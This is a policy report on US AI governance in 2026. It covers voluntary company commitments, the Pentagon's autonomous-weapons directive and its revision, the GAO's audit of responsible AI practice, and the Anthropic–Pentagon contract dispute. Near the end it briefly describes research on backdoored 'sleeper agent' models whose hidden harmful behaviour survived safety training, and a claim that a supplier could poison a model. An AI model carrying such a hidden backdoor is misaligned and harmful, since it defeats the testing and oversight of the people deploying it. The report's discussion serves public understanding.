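Supporters say voluntary arrangements prepare the way for law by letting companies and officials find out what works first. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". There is some evidence for the supporters' view. The reporting duty Biden imposed came three months after the 2023 commitments, and California's SB 53 made companies publish the kind of safety framework that several of them had promised in Seoul.

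In both cases, though, the people in charge already wanted binding rules. The day the Biden White House announced the commitments, it also said it was working on an executive order, and Scott Wiener began trying to regulate frontier developers before the Seoul summit. The voluntary promises helped them by showing that companies could accept the rules. Such promises are less likely to lead to law when the officials who collect them don't want binding rules.

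The Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting one. In October the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. Its jobs include advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Those laws could include a light federal statute, but the wording hardly suggests that the administration wants strong enforcement.

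Critics claim the opposite, that voluntary arrangements take the place of law. The timing of the accord fits their claim, since the companies signed it five weeks before an election in which AI was a major issue, and it let Trump and the companies show that they were acting. But there is no good evidence that it has stopped a bill. Congress had failed to pass a general AI safety law for years before the accord, and Representative Trahan and California both kept working on binding rules after it. The accord may do more to delay a law in 2027, if its supporters ask Congress to wait to see whether the new audits work.

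According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such an organisation for stockbrokers. That organisation can fine brokers or bar them from the business, but only because federal law makes them join and lets the commission overrule it. Without a similar law, an AI organisation could expel a careless developer but could not stop it from training models.

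## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its revision

The White House accord covers how companies control their models. It leaves the military to decide which of its weapons may choose their own targets. The Pentagon's main rule on that subject is Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, Trump ordered the department to rewrite it within 90 days, but in early December the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

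The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop" (a person who approves each attack), though people often describe it in these ways.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense classifies these weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type of target. A missile sent to destroy four tanks that a pilot has spotted is semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to find and destroy any tank of that model is autonomous.

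Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator chooses what it attacks, even if it flies itself, tracks possible targets and times its own shots. A weapon that selects its own targets is still autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it. The directive calls such weapons "operator-supervised".

The classification also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Some homing missiles start searching for a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile will detect only the targets they chose. The same missile could count as autonomous if a crew fired it into an area without first choosing a target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions do need an update, because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons"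 means.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last group probably includes software that only recommends targets to a commander. Such software could matter as much as anything inside a drone if the commander has little time to check its recommendations.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop". Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version, explains in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional. In his view, human judgment means that an accountable person makes an informed decision to use force before the weapon acts, but need not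 approve each target.

Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person could track. The commander exercises judgement by authorising the gun's use, and the operator by switching the mode. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to a future missile that would look for its own target after launch and that no one could overrule. A commander would still have authorised the attack, and an operator launched the missile.

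He thinks talk of a "loop" misleads people by implying constant supervision, which ordinary weapons don't have either. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, as he says, but it lands within a minute or two, roughly where the crew aimed it. A drone might search for hours and come across people nobody knew about at launch. The longer it searches, the less the original decision determines what it hits.

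The directive partly deals with this problem. A weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander can still choose a long search over a large area.

A vague standard is useful because it can be applied differently to different weapons. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to react, and a rule that someone must approve every shot could get them killed. The same rule would be much more reasonable for a drone searching for targets over a town. The drawback of a vague standard is that hardly anyone outside the department could prove that a particular weapon fails to meet it.

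### The two senior reviews

All of these weapons go through testing and a legal review. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
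| Human judgement | The design allows for it | The military has demonstrated it, with trained operators and a usable interface |
| Failures | The design minimises them and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
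| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

All three officials must approve each time, so any one of them can block a weapon. Four kinds of weapon skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
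- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer might.

The Phalanx falls under the exemption for defending ships. But both defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target objects, such as missiles or boats. A sentry gun that chose human targets by itself would need both reviews, even if it only defended a base.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews. The waiver applies only to those reviews, so the requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review stay in force, but the senior officials no longer have to check compliance. The department must now report such waivers to Congress.

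### One drone, from prototype to battlefield

Suppose a company offers the Army a drone that can find and destroy mobile missile launchers without a radio link. An operator marks a search area and launches the drone, which uses a camera and image-recognition software to choose its target.

The company could build and test a prototype without senior approval, because the reviews apply only from formal development onwards. Horowitz lists the belief that the directive restricts research and prototypes among the myths about it.

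Before formal development, the Army would have to determine whether the drone needs a review. The drone is autonomous because the operator chooses a type of target, not particular launchers. It uses explosives and does not defend anything nearby, so no exemption applies. Adding a mode in which the operator picks each launcher would not exempt it, because a weapon with any autonomous mode of this kind needs the reviews.

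At the first review, the Army would have to show how the operator could limit the search, and what the drone would do if it ran out of time or strayed from its area. Without a radio link, the drone could not receive new instructions, so it would have to abort. The Army would also need a testing plan, a preliminary legal opinion and a way to reduce the risk to civilians.

That risk is easy to underestimate. Suppose, hypothetically, that the drone recognises 99% of launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for launchers. In an area with three launchers and 300 lorries, it would identify about three of each as launchers, so about half of its identifications would be wrong. The same software would make far fewer of these mistakes in a desert with almost no lorries. The directive requires the department to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure and says this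 does not mean the lowest possible risk.

Before fielding the drone, the Army would have to test it under realistic conditions, probably including decoys and jamming. It would also have to train operators and prove that engineers could reprogram the drone quickly if it acted in unintended ways. If the Army later wanted the drone to hunt people, it would almost certainly have to repeat both reviews, because the new targets would differ substantially from the approved ones.

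The directive does not prohibit the version that targets people. Horowitz thinks it would be harder to justify, since recognising a ship or a plane is easier than judging whether a person is a lawful target. The reviews would stop it only if at least one of the three officials refused to approve it.

### Have the reviews stopped anything?

Outsiders can't tell whether any weapon has gone through the senior review. None was known to have done so as of 2019, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Developers may have avoided designs that would need a review, or the department may have held reviews and kept them secret.

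The 2023 update was the first major one since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. But *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's announcement, stressed that the core of the policy had not changed. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. Experts told the outlet that the update turned an unclear process into one that officials could follow. The update may therefore have made autonomous weapons easier to approve.

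### The changes of 2026

In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. The memo also created a board to remove obstacles to fielding AI and let it waive requirements not set by statute.

Whether this weakened the human judgement standard is disputed. The memo did not amend the directive, so the standard formally remained in force. But no statute imposes the directive, so the board may have authority over it. Even if the board leaves it alone, a reviewer who has read the memo knows that the Secretary would forgive excessive leniency more readily than excessive strictness. The memo probably weakened the incentive to apply the standard strictly more than it weakened the standard itself.

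The military's April targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. This is compatible with the directive, which already allows operator-supervised weapons, but it relies heavily on the person monitoring. Under the directive, supervision means being able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A drone diving at 50 metres a second from 500 metres away gives its operator ten seconds to notice a mistake and stop the attack. If 20 such drones attacked within the same minute, a single operator would have about three seconds for each.

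Trump ordered the directive rewritten in NSPM-11, and the deadline passed around the start of September. The Department of Defense may have missed it, or it may have finished a new text without releasing it. Keeping the text secret would be a change, because the department cleared both *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and the 2023 directive for public release. Until a new version appears, nobody outside the government can say whether the requirement for human judgement is still in place.

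### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth is building an organisation whose success will depend on getting autonomous weapons to the troops. On 30 September he set up Project Agincourt to create the Autonomous Warfare Command within about a year. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

The November memo that Vincent obtained sets out their timetable. They were to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. They planned to consult Congress by 31 December on the powers they want, and to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. The command should reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October 2027.

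It is unclear how much of this needs a new law. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The Senate must still confirm a four-star commander, and Democrats will probably control the Senate by the time Trump makes a nomination.

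The project will also change what companies are rewarded for. West and Strasiser wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems they expand and which they cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This gives companies good reason to build weapons that work, since a weapon that attacked its own side would presumably lose its funding. They have less reason to avoid harming civilians, unless the exercises include civilians and the judges count harm to them. While a company waits for a senior review, a competitor may also prove its weapon first.

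Officers' careers will depend on autonomy too. The National Law Review reports that the Army is expanding its career fields for uncrewed systems and wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems in service by fiscal 2028. Officers in these fields will need autonomous systems to command, and recommending against buying one is unlikely to help most of them win promotion.

The administration's 2027 budget request is the clearest evidence of its priorities. It included $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that oversees operational testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That office is supposed to check whether weapons, including autonomous ones, work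 in realistic conditions.

Congress may never approve much of the drone money. The administration put it in a separate bill that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes, and by early December that bill appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The Senate's regular spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

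### Disagreement inside the military

"The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said when he announced the command, The Straits Times reported. Drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, which partly supports his claim. But many of those drones have human pilots, so the figure is better evidence that cheap drones are effective than that autonomous ones are.

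Others in the military have been more cautious, including Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command. The Joint Staff has warned of moral and legal dilemmas. Neither Bradley nor the Joint Staff can overrule the Secretary, but the directive gives the uniformed military a veto over individual weapons through the vice chairman, the only serving officer among the reviewers. If the new directive removed him from the reviews, only political appointees would make these decisions, even if the wording on human judgement stayed the same.

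In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his time with a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgement. But soldiers also make terrible mistakes, as his title shows, so a fair test of an autonomous weapon would compare its errors with those of soldiers in the same conditions.

Horowitz shares Hegseth's view that the United States needs more autonomous weapons, especially for a war in the Pacific in which communications might fail. But he blames the delay mostly on misunderstandings of the directive. Many people inside the Pentagon believed that it prohibited autonomous weapons, and he says that fear of bureaucracy has slowed work that the rules allow. If he is right, the department could speed up this work by explaining the directive, without weakening it. It tried this in 2023, but by his own account the misunderstandings persisted. That is a reason to simplify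 the text, but not to drop any of the checks.

His claim is hard to test while the department refuses to discuss its reviews. Knowing how many weapons it has reviewed, and how long each review took, would help show whether the delay comes from the procedure or from fear of it.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could settle part of this argument by putting the human judgement standard into law, so that no future directive could set a lower one. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text in June that would do this. Democrats wrote most of it, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the committee was hardly trying to stop them.

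The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders must have "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. It is also more specific than the directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end an attack, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. Read literally, the supervision requirement could rule out the drone with no radio link, because nobody could supervise it after launch. But the committee based its text on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that allows some exemptions.

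The Coons-Reed bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also make the Secretary categorise each weapon by the level of human judgement it needs. Since 2012, the department has avoided defining "appropriate" in general terms. The bill would require it to decide what the word means in each case, though the Secretary would still make that decision.

Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, added a provision that writes the 2023 policy into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). His own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require the testing office to publish its standards for AI in autonomous weapons and would require regular reports to Congress on weapons in development. The committee adopted substantial parts of that bill.

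Other provisions of the committee's text would:

- write the existing senior reviews into law
- create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- ban the use of AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not to choose nuclear targets
- ban the use of the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

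The testing office would have to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected, so the law would have little effect unless Congress rejected the proposed cut to the office's budget.

Another section would authorise a robotics command much like the one Hegseth wants, with its own budget line and career fields. The command would also have authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review. It would therefore help judge whether the autonomous weapons it exists to field are ready. Only the Senate bill has this section, so it may be dropped in negotiations with the House.

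None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill in July, but the full Senate never voted on the committee's version because Democrats objected to its spending level and to the conflict with Iran. Staff have been negotiating a joint text since September, according to Legal 500. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle that text at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December. Even if both chambers agree, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, is unsure whether Trump would sign the bill.

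Legal 500 does not list human control of weapons among the major unresolved issues. This suggests the provisions are not holding up the bill, but it also means negotiators could drop them with little opposition. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January, Democrats could put the same language into their own version, though Trump could veto it.

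## How far the Pentagon follows its responsible AI principles

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, but much of the Pentagon's AI does other work, such as searching satellite images, advising commanders or planning cyber operations. The department's 2020 ethical principles and a 2021 memo on implementing them cover all its AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review dated 14 October 2026 by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examines how far the department has put the principles into practice.

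### Five principles and six tenets

The Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgement and remain answerable for what the system does.
- **Equitable:** developers take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how the system works, and auditors can check its methods, data and design.
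- **Reliable:** the system has defined uses, and testers check that it is safe and effective in those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed these principles and added six "tenets", which are mostly about how the department should organise itself.

| Tenet | What it means in practice |
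|---|---|
| Governance | Somebody oversees the project and is accountable for it |
| Warfighter trust | Users get training, and testing and real-time monitoring show whether the system works |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Managers deal with risks from design through purchase to use |
| Requirements validation | The system's written requirements include responsible AI |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | The department works with universities, industry and allies on shared norms |
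| AI workforce | The department recruits, trains and keeps people who can do all this |

The 2021 memo is not an instruction, so a project manager who ignores a tenet has disregarded the previous leadership's advice but has probably not broken a rule. The Department of Defense tried to make the tenets more concrete in its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), which divided them into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", and assigned each to an office. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) was to write the guidance, while the services and agencies did most of the work with their own staff and money. In April 2026, nearly four years later, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

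### What the GAO asked

The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. It chose the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies, two of which do intelligence work. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher.

The ten projects differ a lot. The Azerbaijani news agency Report describes most of them in *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026). The Army plans to put AI sensors on its future XM30 fighting vehicle to find and track enemy drones. The Marines are testing a network of AI agents to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. Intelligence agencies already use AI to find military objects in satellite images and video.

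The answers in the table come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do any of its requirements match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
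| Has the component taken any step to apply the governance tenet? | Ten yes |
| Has it set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine yes |

The four officials who had found no risks are more worrying than the six who had found some. A careful team is supposed to look for risks, and any system that recognises targets automatically will sometimes get one wrong.

The missing requirements are more serious. Contractors build a system to its written requirements, and testers check it against them. If target recognition software isn't required to warn its operator when an identification is uncertain, the contractor has no duty to build the warning and the testers have little reason to look for it. KJZZ describes the finding more mildly, saying the requirements weren't "aligned" with the tenets, which could include requirements that partly matched them.

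Monitoring matters because a system can get worse after it passes its tests. Suppose the software mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for missile launchers in testing, but 3% once winter changes the look of the landscape. Among 300 lorries, it would now wrongly flag nine instead of three. Unless someone checks the outputs, no one will know there is a reason to switch the system off.

### What ten projects can show

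The GAO warned that the survey does not represent the whole department. Its ten projects were not chosen at random, and it gives the Army the same weight as a small agency. Even in a random sample of ten, a result of four would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Officials were also describing their own projects, so their reports of falling short are more credible than their reports of compliance.

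The survey does support the narrower claim that the memo did not reliably reach the people who write requirements. Four years after the memo, four projects in four different parts of the department had no requirements based on its tenets.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, closing about five months before Hegseth issued his January 2026 AI strategy. The strategy therefore can't have caused the answers, although press coverage reported them alongside its demand for speed. Hegseth had been Secretary for less than seven months when the survey closed, and most of the delay in carrying out the 2021 memo happened under the administration that wrote it.

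### Three people for ten posts

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help projects follow the principles. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for it, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). By February 2026 the department had filled three of them, and it had 378 reported projects. Ten people could not have supervised that many projects closely either, but they could have trained staff and answered questions, and officials told the GAO they wanted more access to such expertise.

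CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The head of the office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department transferred the office to the under secretary for research and engineering. The reorganisation may not be over. A notice carried by Soldier Systems (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports the Maven targeting software, and this office may be the CDAO under a new name.

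The department's Responsible AI Working Council, where its components share advice, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out what others had done. Meetings alone would not have solved some other problems. The Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said its suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms.

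The GAO recommended that the CDAO address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter setting out who does what and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short to judge.

The Pentagon's record on earlier advice is a better guide. The GAO had already recommended that it set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and in August 2024 promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it would need more money to finish the work. By September 2025 it had sent the GAO no further information. The GAO has now suggested that Congress order the department to act on this recommendation and on another open one, which is to define which organisations are responsible for which AI work, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council,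 Staffing*. The department could also satisfy the new staffing recommendation, which asks it to "address" the division's needs, by deciding that three people are enough.

### Fewer independent testers

The reliability principle depends on testing by people who have no stake in the result. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 for this purpose. The military services run most tests themselves, but the office approves their test plans for major weapons and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

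In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the fielding of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The administration later proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, which suggests that he did not see the May cuts as a one-time removal of waste.

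Hegseth has a point that testing can be slow and badly organised. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes another GAO report, which compared the Pentagon with companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes and regularly ask users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for its largest weapons programmes mostly leave these practices out. But the GAO's remedy was to involve testers sooner, which is harder with half as many testers in the one office that is independent of the military services. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of that report's 13 recommendations. The Navy rejected one that would have formalised continuous user feedback, saying its policy already covered this.

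### What Congress asked for, and what went into contracts

Congress has started to turn some of this into law. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a team led by the CDAO to write a common framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework is due in June 2027 and must cover testing, security and compliance with the ethical principles. Because the requirement is law, a Secretary can't cancel it by memo. But the department will write the standards and apply them to its own systems, and the CDAO has said it probably won't hire more responsible AI staff.

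A Senate bill would also make large AI suppliers report incidents. This could help with the Air Force's complaint about opaque models, because a supplier may learn of a fault from another customer long before a military unit finds it. The bill is not law, so for now the Pentagon would have to get such reports through its contracts.

The Pentagon recently showed that it can write contract terms about how a model behaves. On 20 October 2026, six days after the GAO review, its contracting policy office sent buyers templates for enforcing "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models. The Vanguard USA, relaying a DefenseScoop report, describes three documents. Buyers use one to choose what a supplier must disclose, another to tell bidders what documents to provide, and a third to write the terms into the contract.

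The rules behind the templates come from a July 2025 order by Trump, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and White House guidance issued that December. The guidance tells agencies to treat compliance as a condition of payment, and to write contracts that let the agency terminate if a supplier refuses to fix a violation. It does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. It may therefore not be binding for the systems where the responsible AI principles matter most.

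Trump's neutrality principles went from an order to a contract template in 15 months, but after four years, four of ten projects were still not applying the requirements tenet. The comparison is a little unfair to the department, because the White House made the neutrality rules mandatory and nobody outside the Pentagon had done the same for the tenets. Adding a standard clause to a contract is also much easier than defining "reliable" for a drone. Some of the neutrality disclosures might even help, because a reseller may have to reveal the filters and hidden instructions it adds to someone else's model.

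Hegseth's January strategy is better evidence of what the department wanted for itself. It made the "objectivity" of models a primary criterion for buying them. It also said that responsible AI means using models without suppliers' limits on lawful military use. None of the five principles from 2020 contains anything like that. Hegseth told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with his strategy, so he may intend to keep the term "responsible AI" and change what it means.

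### Neglect, early projects or too few experts?

Alissa Czyz of the GAO pointed out that some of the ten projects were at an early stage. This could easily explain why three officials did not know about monitoring, since nobody has to plan a prototype's monitoring in detail. It explains the missing requirements less well, because requirements come early in a project and usually cost more to add after a contractor has settled the design.

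A shortage of skilled people is also plausible, but it fits these two offices poorly. A shortage would show up as failed attempts to hire, but the CDAO said it was unlikely to try hiring, and the testing office lost its people because Hegseth removed them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) did identify access to experts as a problem for agencies buying AI, including the Pentagon, and private companies pay AI specialists far more than the government can.

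Deliberate neglect does not explain the whole period well. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth became Secretary, and resumed during his tenure. Its officials said they had been busy with guidance on generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. The department had also finished 35 of its 64 tasks by April 2026.

The decisions since 2025 look more deliberate. Hegseth halved the testing office and gave his reasons, and officials told auditors that the vacancies would probably stay open. In a letter on 21 September 2026, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons said they were increasingly concerned that agencies were putting adopting AI quickly ahead of governing it well. Hegseth would probably agree that speed is being put first but reject the criticism, since he has argued that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

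The department used to say that responsible AI would speed up its work. In its 2022 plan, it promised that responsible AI would let it "move faster", because troops adopt tools they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology still makes this argument. He told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. If the department's leaders believed this, they would have a selfish reason to fill the seven empty posts, and doing so would cost almost nothing by Pentagon standards.

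## Anthropic against the Pentagon: who sets the limits on military use

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 and its responsible AI principles whenever it likes, but it needs a supplier's agreement to change a contract. Anthropic's terms barred two military uses of Claude. When the company refused to lift those bans in February 2026, the Pentagon excluded it from defence work, and the two sides were still in court in early December.

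### How AI companies came to accept military work

AI companies once ruled out far more military uses. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image recognition to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. After thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, the company decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Palantir later took over much of the work on Maven.

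These bans did not last. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses but kept a ban on developing weapons. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. By July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

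Anthropic was an early supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic let these customers use Claude for purposes that its commercial terms restricted, including offensive cyber operations, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

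### "All lawful uses"

In September 2025 the department told Anthropic to make Claude available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA. The two sides were discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Anthropic offered to drop every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

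Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not yet address what AI made possible. For example, an agency can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. It would need an enormous staff to turn those records into profiles of millions of people, but an AI model could do much of the work.

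The term "all lawful uses" would therefore have permitted some of what worried Anthropic. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them. Hegseth had already answered that question in his January AI strategy, where he ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon AI contract.

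On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

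Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The break and the designations

At 3:47 pm the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

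Read literally, that last instruction could have crippled the company. Amazon and Google, which rent it computing power, are defence contractors. So is SpaceX, which has since agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Under Hegseth's order, that deal would have put SpaceX's military business at risk.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. They were based on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

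### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. The table compares the laws and the rulings. Its account of the second ruling comes from the National Law Review.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
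| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
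| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld by 2 to 1 on 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco decided that Anthropic was not an adversary. She read the first law as a defence against covert acts, such as a foreign agent hiding malicious code in a system, and not against a company arguing openly about its contract terms.

The government's explanation of the risk also changed during the case. Michael first said Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that the company cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

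Testing may not catch everything. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models with hidden harmful behaviour that survived safety training. But a malicious developer at any AI company could attempt the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

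Lin also found procedural failures. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and tell Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

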